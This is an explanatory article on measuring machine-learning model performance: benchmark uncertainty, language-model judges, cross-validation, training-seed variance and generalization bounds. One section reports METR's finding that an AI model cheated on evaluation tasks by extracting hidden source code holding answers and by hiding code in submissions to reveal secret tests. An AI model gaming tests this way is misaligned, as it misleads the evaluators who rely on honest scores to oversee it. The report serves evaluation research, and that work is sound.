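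Some testers try to avoid randomness in answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At zero, the model in principle always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. If his example were a true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero would always correctly answer the questions it previously had a better than even chance of getting right, and would always get the others wrong. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for generalized accuracy would stay at 5.0 points no matter how often the tester repeated the questions.

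Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the questions, some of which a tester can check. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. They were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the logic task, and adding questions would help more with the table task.

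### Judges, prompts and the "40 to 60%" figure

Tests of written answers often use another language model as a judge, for instance to decide whether a reply is safe. The score then depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. If one judge consistently grades three points more leniently than the average judge, grading more answers will not remove that error. With a standard error of 0.5 points from the choice of questions and a standard deviation of three points between judges, the total uncertainty is √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3.0 points.

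Messing separated these sources of variation for a set of 141 safety items, each a prompt with a model's reply. Three judges graded every item under five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for a total of 50,760 gradings. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 17%. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than half a percent, so a tester would gain more from adding a second judge than from improving the instructions.

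In another experiment, judges scored replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had about the right coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result of that judge and prompt. Messing measured coverage against the average of all three judges and five prompts, not against the human votes. The experiment shows how far the result from one judge and prompt can differ from that average, but the average itself could be wrong.

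An early version of Messing's paper states that ordinary standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the corrected ones across its experiments. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, repeats the figure as a finding about typical evaluations, which goes beyond the evidence. The current version of Messing's paper puts the gap at 53 to 70%, and only for two applications, the safety ratings and the labelling of political ideology.

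The figure does not fit tests with an answer key either. In the early version's experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 91 to 93% of the time. A standard error only about 10% too small would be enough to produce that shortfall. Testers should therefore expect large corrections where language models grade answers that are open to interpretation, and should measure the correction with a small pilot study instead of applying a standard percentage.

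### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even an interval that allows for variation between judges and prompts does not account for leaked questions, faulty answer keys or the possibility that another training run might have produced a different model. The tester must also decide what counts as a success before calculating the interval. An evaluation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, shows how much can depend on that decision.

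METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

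| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard interval ends at 40 hours, but counting the cheating as success produces an estimate more than 20 times the standard estimate. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the results under one scoring rule. Running more tasks would not settle which rule is right.

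Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and these were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more.

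METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

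## Cross-validation and the cost of retraining

A held-out test requires enough data to spare some from training. A hospital with 60,000 discharges can set aside 10,000 of them, but a clinic with 100 labelled scans has too few for either training or testing. If it sets aside 20, Hoeffding's margin is 27 percentage points, and the model loses a fifth of its training data. Cross-validation lets the clinic test on all 100 scans, but requires training the model several times.

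### Five folds of 20 patients

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the cases and divides them into k equal groups, called folds. With 100 patients and k = 5, the analyst trains five models. Each learns from 80 patients and predicts the other 20, so every patient gets one prediction from a model that did not train on them. The results might look like this:

| Fold tested | Folds used for training | Mistakes | Error |
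|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| All | | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The spread from 10% to 30% is about what chance would produce. If the true error is 20%, the error measured on 20 patients has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

The clinic then usually trains a sixth model on all 100 patients and deploys that one. The estimate of 20% comes from models trained on less data, so it is typically a little too high. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) simulated logistic regressions with 100 cases and 20 predictors. In one setting, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average estimate of 30.4%, while the models trained on all 100 cases had an average true error of 28.7%. Using more folds reduces this bias because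 each model trains on more of the data.

### Leaving out one case at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are cases. For 100 patients, this would normally take 100 training runs, but in linear regression the analyst can get the same result from a single fit:

error when left out = residual / (1 − leverage)

The residual here comes from the model trained on all cases. A case's leverage is how much the model's prediction for that case would rise if its own recorded outcome rose by 1. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to four patients, to predict days in hospital from the number of earlier admissions:

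| Earlier admissions | Days in hospital | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.14 | −0.14 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.57 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 4.00 |

Without the last patient, the other three lie exactly on the line "days = admissions + 1", which predicts 6 days for someone with five earlier admissions. The last patient stayed 10 days, so the error is 4, which matches the formula. The small residual of 0.43 was misleading because this patient had pulled the line towards their own outcome.

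To see why the formula works, suppose the last patient had stayed exactly the 6 days predicted by the line fitted without them. Adding a point that already lies on the line would not move it, so a fit to all four patients would also predict 6. The real stay is longer by the left-out error, e. Predictions in linear regression are fixed weighted sums of the outcomes, so replacing 6 days with the real stay raises the prediction by leverage × e. The residual is therefore e − leverage × e, or e × (1 − leverage), and dividing it by (1 − leverage) recovers e.

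This argument holds only if the model has a single best solution and each prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the outcomes. A deep network meets neither condition, because its solution also depends on the random seed and its learned features depend on the outcomes. Logistic regression has no such exact formula either, but refitting a ten-parameter model 100 times is quick. For a network, the analyst must either retrain it or use an approximation such as influence functions.

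### Which model the estimate describes

The clinic wants to know the error of the model it will deploy. Bates and colleagues distinguish this from the average error of models that the same training method would produce from other data sets of the same size. They prove that, in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates this average more precisely than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand.

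Suppose a linear model is fitted to one data set, and a second data set has the same patients' measurements but different random noise in the outcomes. Their result implies that if the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, cross-validation on the second data set estimates the model's true error as well as cross-validation on the first does. The true error depends only on the model's coefficients, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, and with this kind of noise the coefficients and residuals are independent. So if the clinic got a poor model because its sample was unlucky, it cannot tell from the estimate.

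The proof covers only linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the error of the particular model. The distinction matters little for a model with few parameters trained on very many cases, since different samples of that size produce nearly the same model. Deep networks call for additional caution because the final training run may produce a network that behaves differently from all those tested in the folds.

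A held-out test avoids this problem if the developers deploy the exact model they tested. The problem returns if they then retrain the model on all the data, as many do. Bates and colleagues consider the resulting error in the interval too small to be a major worry in practice, at least for the models they simulated.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

With 20 mistakes in 100 predictions, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval of 12% to 28%. The formula assumes the 100 results are independent. But any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 patients, and one unusual patient can affect four of the five models. The numbers of mistakes in different folds therefore tend to rise and fall together.

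Very weak correlations are enough to matter. If σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ the average correlation between two results, the variance of the average over n cases is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the same design effect that grouped test questions produce, except that the whole data set acts as one group. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.02. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider to reach the intended 10%.

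An analyst can't fully correct this by examining the five fold results more closely. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of the variance can be computed from a single run of cross-validation.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation measures how wrong cross-validation's error estimate tends to be. The analyst sets aside one fold and runs ordinary cross-validation on the others, then trains a model on all the others and tests it on the fold set aside. The analyst compares the two error rates and repeats the procedure for every fold and for many random divisions of the data.

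The difference between the two error rates has two sources, the error of the cross-validation estimate and the noise from testing on only one fold. On average,

(difference)² = (error of the estimate)² + (noise of the outer fold)²

The analyst can estimate the noise in the outer fold's error rate with the ordinary formula, because the model it tests was trained without that fold. For the clinic, a fold of 20 patients with a 20% error rate has a variance of 80 squared percentage points. If the squared differences average 130, the remaining 50 comes from error in the cross-validation estimate. Bates and colleagues multiply this by (k − 1)/k, here 4/5, to allow for the smaller samples in the inner runs. This gives 40, so the standard error is 6.3 points instead of 4. They also correct the estimate for the bias from smaller training sets.

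The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the true error of the fitted model in some of their experiments. A correct method would miss 10% of the time.

| Data | Cases | Predictors | Usual interval missed | Nested interval missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, yes-or-no outcome | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% |
| Simulated, yes-or-no outcome | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% |
| Simulated, correlated predictors | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% |
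| Crop type from radar and optical data | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% |
| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% |

The nested intervals are better in every row, but still too narrow in two. In ordinary linear regression with 20 predictors, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, found the same problem in models that predict survival times, and it was again worse when the predictors outnumbered the patients.

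"Nested cross-validation" is also the name of an older method, in which an inner round of cross-validation chooses the settings and an outer round tests the result. If an analyst instead tries many settings and reports the best cross-validation score, that score is partly luck. The older method removes this source of bias but does not by itself produce a valid interval.

### The cost, and a shortcut for regression

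Ordinary cross-validation with k folds takes k training runs. One round of the nested method with five folds takes 15, five with one fold left out and ten with two left out. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions of the data, which makes 3,000 runs with five folds and 11,000 with ten. The whole procedure took about ten seconds for their logistic regression with 1,000 predictors. For a network that takes an hour to train, ordinary five-fold cross-validation would take five hours, and the nested version with 200 divisions would take 125 days.

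For some regressions, a single fit is now enough to compute the nested interval. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) extends the leverage formula from single cases to whole folds and pairs of folds, so matrix calculations replace the thousands of fits. The method requires squared-error loss and predictions that are fixed weighted sums of the training outcomes. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, and some methods for fitting smooth curves meet these conditions, but logistic regression and deep networks don't.

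Cross-validation remains practical in deep learning when each training run is short, for example when a clinic trains a small network on a few hundred scans. It also suits probes, which are simple models fitted to the features inside a trained network. If the probe is a ridge regression, the leverage formula applies. But cross-validation then covers only the probe, since leaving out a case does not remove that case's effect on the network's features. Fine-tuning has the same limitation because all the models in five-fold cross-validation start from the same weights. If the original training text contained the test cases, every fold is contaminated.

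Most developers of expensive models divide the data only once. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) wrote that deep learning uses fixed training, validation and test sets because training is expensive. Researchers may add a few runs with new seeds if they can afford them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) studies tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. It reports three seeds for training runs on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), but only one for runs on 1.5 billion, because repeating those was too expensive. In the runs with three seeds, the same version of the tool came first every time on only 9 of 34 measures.

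Other evaluators test a finished model without retraining it. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports intervals calculated by resampling the test items. These show the uncertainty about one finished model, which is what a buyer needs, but not whether the developer's training method would produce an equally good model if run again.

### How much scores vary between training runs

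Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting how protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training cases.

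They also repeated the search for good training settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of settings added as much variance as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements over the previous best model, so some of those improvements may have been luck.

Ideally, researchers would repeat the hyperparameter search for every training run, but this takes a great deal of computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a researcher can search once and still get a good estimate of average performance, as long as every later run uses a new data split, new starting weights and a new data order. If all runs share one split, adding more runs won't remove that split's effect from the average. Bouthillier and colleagues report that varying all three brought the estimate closer to the ideal procedure's, with 1/51 of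 the computation.

Newer measurements compare the variation between training runs with the variation from sampling the test data. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), statistical models such as random forests hardly varied over 100 seeds, whereas deep models varied severely. Resampling the test cases produced only about a tenth as much variation as changing the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test.

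These results don't directly contradict the 2021 study, because Bouthillier and colleagues redrew both the training and the test cases, while the 2025 experiment resampled only the test cases. The amount of training data may matter too. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes models adapted to new image collections from a few examples. The standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28% of the mean score, and on one collection the scores were 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0. No single percentage for seed variation fits all these cases, so developers have to measure it on their own task.

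Training a model only a few times may also miss the worst outcomes. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained models with 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments on image classification and forecasting. The scores were often not normally distributed, and some runs were far worse than the rest. Forecasting models had nearly three times as many of these failed runs as image classifiers. Larger models were not consistently more stable, and in image classification a good average score did not predict stability.

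If 2% of training runs fail badly, five runs will include a failure only about 10% of the time. A clinic that uses five-fold cross-validation could therefore get five good results and then deploy a sixth model that fails. Testing that model on held-out cases could reveal the failure, but the clinic has none left.

### Folds that share patients, sites or periods

Cross-validation can also fail completely if related cases end up in different folds. Suppose the clinic's 100 scans come from 50 patients with two scans each, and half the patients have the disease. A network learns to recognise individual patients but nothing about the disease. It gives the right answer if the patient's other scan is in the training data, and guesses otherwise.

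With five random folds, the other scan is in the training data 80 times out of 99, so the measured accuracy is about 90%, although accuracy on new patients is 50%. Leave-one-out makes the error worse because the other scan is always in the training data, and the measured accuracy is 100%. If the analyst keeps both scans of each patient in the same fold, the estimate falls to the correct 50%. The *WILDS* tissue images have a documented overlap of this kind, with 30 shared slides.

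The right way to form folds depends on where the model will be used. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the example of predicting students' marks. Leaving out one student at a time shows how well a model predicts marks for new students at schools already in the training data. Estimating its accuracy at new schools requires leaving out whole schools. A hospital group faces the same choice between leaving out patients and leaving out hospitals.

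With data collected over time, random folds let a model train on days just before and after the day it has to predict. Neighbouring days tend to be similar, so the score will be too high. Keevers recommends training on earlier periods and testing on later ones, possibly with a gap between them.

The shared clue can also come from data collection. Keevers cites a random forest that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity partly because the word "Posting" was frequent in one group's headers. Random folds put this quirk in both the training and the test data, which raised the model's score even though the pattern was unlikely to recur in later posts. Data preparation can also cause leaks, for instance if an analyst rescales the inputs using the average of all cases before dividing the data into folds.

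### The case against relying on cross-validation

Keevers argues that cross-validation is not enough to validate a model, even when the folds are properly separated. He uses the term for any division into training and test data, so most of his objections apply equally to an ordinary held-out test. One is that the test folds share any defects in the training data, such as wrong recorded answers or missing groups. Another is that image classifiers with excellent test scores can fail in use after changes to the image too small for people to notice.

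His main example of a failure over time is Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza activity from internet searches. It matched official figures in 2007 but got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. The exact cause is unclear, though both the search engine and people's habits had changed. Splitting the earlier data differently could not have tested the model on changes that had not yet happened.

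These examples show that a good cross-validation score isn't enough evidence that a model will work in deployment, though cross-validation may still be good at estimating average error on cases like those in the data. Keevers himself recommends modified forms of it for student data and time series. He also complains that the k-fold estimate has no clear statistical interpretation, because it mixes the performance of a training method with that of a particular model. Bates and colleagues later largely resolved this for linear regression by showing that the estimate mainly measures the training method's performance.

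A clear measure of success is not enough to make cross-validation reliable if the task can change. Keevers thinks the method works well for problems with such a measure, such as chess. But his report also describes a system that learned to play the video game Breakout, which has a clear score, and failed when the paddle was moved slightly.

He recommends adding expert review, diverse teams, better experimental design and monitoring after deployment. Several of these address problems that no test on existing data can detect, and monitoring could have caught the flu model's errors as official figures came in. But the report collects examples from other publications and does not test these remedies, so it gives no evidence of how many failures expert reviewers would find.

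## Error bounds computed from the training data

Expert review and monitoring take time, and a held-out test uses up labelled cases that could have improved the model. Statisticians have therefore looked for an upper limit on the true error that depends only on the training error and a measure of the model's complexity. Such a limit is easy to calculate and moderately useful for a regression with ten parameters, but the same calculation gives a limit above 100% for an ordinary deep network. Since 2017, researchers have found ways to lower it, usually by changing the model or using extra data.

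### From k models to b bits

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training error, but a union bound gives a limit if it covers every model that training could have returned. As in Arora and Zhang's calculation, a file of b bits can describe at most 2^b models. Since ln(2^b) is b ln 2, the limit for n training cases becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

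The developers must fix the file format before they see the data. Arora and Zhang's descriptions could refer to the training data because the error estimate came from a separate test set. Here the estimate comes from the training data, so the file can't refer to that data.

A logistic regression with ten parameters of 32 bits each takes b = 320 bits. With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, b ln 2 + ln(1/δ) is about 225, so the margin is √(225 / 20,000), or 10.6 percentage points. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces the margin to 5.4 points if the rounded model fits equally well. A held-out test with 10,000 cases would have a margin of 1.2 points.

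The network from the running example has ten million parameters, or 320 million bits. Even with a million training cases, the margin is about 10.5, or over 1,000 percentage points. Such a limit is called vacuous because the error can't exceed 100% anyway. To reduce the margin to ten percentage points, the developers would have to compress the network to about 29,000 bits, or 0.003 bits per parameter.

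### Networks that fit random labels

Counting bits is crude, and researchers long hoped that a better measure of a network's capacity would give a useful error bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed why many such measures must fail. They replaced the labels on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, but their error on new pictures was 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

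If a limit holds for any data and its margin depends only on the network's design and the number of cases, that margin must be at least 90 points. Otherwise the limit would be false for the networks trained on random labels. The same design trained on the correct labels gets the same margin, although its true error is low. The experiment therefore rules out every useful limit of this type, but not limits that depend on the data or on the particular weights that training found.

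A bound based on description length is vacuous for a network that has memorized random labels, as it should be. Random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories carry about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them usually can't be compressed into a smaller file in any format. With 166,000 bits and 50,000 cases, the margin is 107 percentage points. A network that has learned something simpler might fit into a much smaller file.

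### A model that fails on a typical sample

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied uniform bounds, which guarantee that, for nearly every sample, the sample error is close to the true error for every model in a set. They argued that such a bound can be vacuous even if the set contains only models that training would return.

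A round-number version of their linear example shows how. Each case has one informative input, which is +7 for one class and −7 for the other, and 10,000 irrelevant inputs, each +1 or −1 at random. The model's weights are the sum of 100 training cases, with the second class counted negatively, which is the result of one training step from zero weights. To classify a case, the model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The prediction is correct if this total, multiplied by the correct class's sign, is positive.

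For a new case, the informative input contributes 100 × 7 × 7, or 4,900, to the total. The irrelevant inputs contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the model is wrong less than once in a million cases. But if someone reverses the signs of all the irrelevant inputs in the training set, the model gets practically all 100 cases wrong. Each training case helped set the weights, and after the reversal this contributes −10,000 to the case's own total, which falls to about −5,100.

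The reversed set is exactly as likely as the original training set, because the irrelevant inputs are random signs. The model's true error is near zero, but its error on the reversed set is near 100%. A uniform bound that covers this model and this sample therefore needs a margin of almost 100 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained to distinguish points on two nested spheres.

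The argument shows that uniform bounds can fail in constructed examples, but it does not prove that they fail for every network in use. It also concerns bounds in both directions, whereas a buyer needs only an upper limit on the true error, and the sample error on the reversed set was above the true error, not below it. A simpler copy of the model can also avoid the problem. In the example, a copy that keeps only the informative input makes no mistakes. Naming that input out of 10,001 and its sign takes about 14 bits, so the description-length limit on the copy's error is 25%, from only 100 cases.

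### Compression and randomisation

Most later work uses copies of this kind. One approach compresses the network into a short file. The other, called PAC-Bayes, replaces the single network with a probability distribution over networks. The developer fixes a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. Training produces another distribution Q, the posterior, and each prediction comes from a network drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

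average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n))

n is again the number of training cases, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as training moves Q away from P. If Q always picks the same network h, the divergence equals −ln P(h). If the prior P also gives a network of b bits the probability 2^(−b), the divergence is b ln 2, so compression is a special case of PAC-Bayes.

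Randomisation can lower the bound because it makes each weight less exact. Storing one weight in 32 bits adds 22.2 to the numerator. If instead the prior for the weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training changes this to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight adds only 1.9, which is the divergence between the two distributions. The bound improves only if the network still predicts well when its weights vary that much.

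Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched directly for the posterior with the lowest error bound. For a network that separates the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the bound was about 16%, while the randomised network's actual error rate was about 3%. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) applied the compression approach to language models the size of GPT-2. They restricted training so that a small set of numbers determined all the changes to the weights, and then rounded those numbers. This compression made the models considerably worse.

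The same formula can cover the choice of a prompt, the instruction given to a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses as its prior the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, so short, natural prompts add little to the error limit. An automatic search for prompts that detect hate speech found "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and an error limit of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A long prompt that listed religion, ethnicity and other characteristics had a lower training error, 8.7%, but its limit was 163%. Even the better limit is only slightly below the 50% error expected from guessing.

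### A claimed bound for unmodified networks

A bound for a compressed or randomised copy of a network doesn't cover the original, which is usually the one deployed. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a bound for the original network. They divide the space of possible inputs into 200 regions, chosen independently of the training set and the network. Their bound depends partly on how the training examples are spread across these regions.

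For 30 public ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, the bound adds 36.7 percentage points to the training error when the regions are placed randomly, and 26.5 points when they follow clusters in ImageNet's validation photographs. ConvNeXt Large, which has 198 million parameters, has a training error of 3.8%, so the bound with clustered regions is 30.3%, compared with a test error of 15.6%.

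The formula gives every network the same margin, so the limit ranks networks by training error alone. ViT-L/16, another of the 30 networks, has a limit of 30.0%, slightly lower than ConvNeXt Large's, but its test error is higher, at 20.3%.

The fixed margin also gives a strong reason to doubt the theorem. Than and Phan assume only independent cases and a loss with a fixed range, and they let the network depend on the training data in any way. A program that stores the label of every training photograph and mislabels all others meets these conditions. Its training error is 0%, so the theorem would limit its true error to 26.5%, but the true error is practically 100%. Networks that fit random labels pose the same problem.

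The theorem therefore needs a further condition that excludes memorisation. The gap seems to be in a step of the proof outline that treats the trained network as if it were fixed before the data were drawn. Without that condition, the 30 bounds are not guarantees.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler model

Another way to cover the original network is to compare it with a surrogate, a simpler model that has a guarantee of its own. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. It follows that

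true error of original ≤ true error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires new cases but no labels, because it only compares the two models' answers. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) tested the method on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which had a test error of 5.8%. It measured disagreement on about 9,000 images and tried several kinds of surrogate. All the bounds in the table hold with 99% probability except the partition bound, to which the objection above applies.

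| Source of the guarantee | Limit for the original network |
|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 17.4% |
| Randomised surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 28.1% |
| Compressed surrogate | 35.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a few selected cases | 57.1% |
| No surrogate, partition bound of Than and Phan | 90.6% |
| No surrogate, bound based on the size of the weights | about 4 × 10²¹% |

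The best result comes from testing a surrogate on held-out data in the ordinary way. The guarantees for the PAC-Bayes and compressed surrogates are also close to held-out tests, because Bazinet and colleagues first trained these surrogates on between 50% and 70% of the data and calculated the guarantees from only the rest. The divergence between the PAC-Bayes surrogate's prior and posterior was only 1.6, so the remaining data had hardly changed the network. The compressed surrogate improved only marginally, if at all, after its initial training.

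A good error bound for a surrogate can also yield a weak one for the original model. The compressed surrogate had an error bound of 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original added about 15 points, more than twice the original's test error. An original that is much more accurate than its surrogate must disagree with it often, and the formula counts every disagreement as a possible mistake by the original.

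### Bounds for language models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also use a simplified copy to bound the original model's error. They pass the activity of one layer of a language model through a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The copy may use only P of the dictionary's m features. Their bound adds up the copy's measured loss, the difference in loss between the original and the rebuilt model, an allowance for inputs that need other features, and a margin that covers every possible choice of P features.

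Loss here is measured in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 Small can produce gives a loss of log₂ 50,257, or 15.62 bits. The copy's measured loss was 7.37 bits on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and the limit for the original was 14.84 bits, only 0.78 bits better than guessing. The measured loss corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 165, and the limit corresponds to 1 in 29,000. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the limit was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing.

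Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal see the bound mainly as an explanation. They argue that language models generalise because their internal activity needs few features, and they concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. The GPT-2 figures support this explanation only weakly, since the copy used 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. The margin for the choice of features, about 7 bits, is also much larger than it needs to be. The formula limits the logarithm of the number of choices to about 24,600, but the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the 177 unused features is only about 1,050. Using that number would lower the bound to about 9.3 bits.

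The limit also depends heavily on the sample used to select the features. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal selected them using 1,000 sequences instead of 6,250, GPT-2's limit rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than the baseline.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The language model attempts each problem many times, and training makes its successful answers more likely. They trained a "teacher" this way, starting from the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a "student" with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate the teacher, and rounded each number to one of five values. For mathematics, a file of 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, can turn the base model into the student.

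Since this bound concerns accuracy, it is a lower limit. With n training problems, of which the researchers sampled m and had the student answer each r times, it is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) × √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(3/δ)) / (2n)) − √(ln(3/δ) / (2m))

The term 2 ln b accounts for not knowing the file's length before training ends. The factor 1 + 1/√r allows for randomness in the answers, and the last term allows for measuring accuracy on only a sample of the problems. For mathematics, n was 456,285, m was 4,096 and r was 64. The two margins are 8.6 and 2.2 points, so the lower limit is about 11 points below the measured accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the lower limits were 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

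This result is much stronger than the one for GPT-2, but it covers only the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, not the teacher. The 7,726 bits also describe only the change to the base model, and the calculation assumes that the base model was fixed independently of the training problems. The mathematics problems come from a public collection, so if Qwen's training text contained some of them, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Public benchmarks are vulnerable to the same contamination.

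### Would a held-out test be tighter?

Several of these bounds use data that could have gone into a held-out test. The table compares each bound with the one Hoeffding's inequality would give if the same data were used for such a test, at the same confidence level. Testing this way would require labeling the surrogate method's 9,000 pictures and keeping the mathematics model's 4,096 sampled problems out of training, which would remove less than 1% of that model's training set.

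| Bound | Model it covers | Gap between limit and measured result | Cases for a held-out test | Margin of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan, ConvNeXt Large | Original, if the theorem can be repaired | 14.7 points | 50,000 photographs | 0.5 points |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | Original | 7.5 bits | 70,000 sequences | 0.07 bits |
| Bazinet and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Original | 11.5 points | 9,000 pictures | 1.6 points |
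| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | Compressed student | 10.9 points | 4,096 problems | 1.9 points |

The held-out test gives a tighter bound in every row, and it works for any frozen model, including the teacher. Zhu and colleagues prove that the penalty for file length disappears when the evaluation problems are independent of the model. The training bounds are as vulnerable to wrong labels and distribution shift as a held-out test is.

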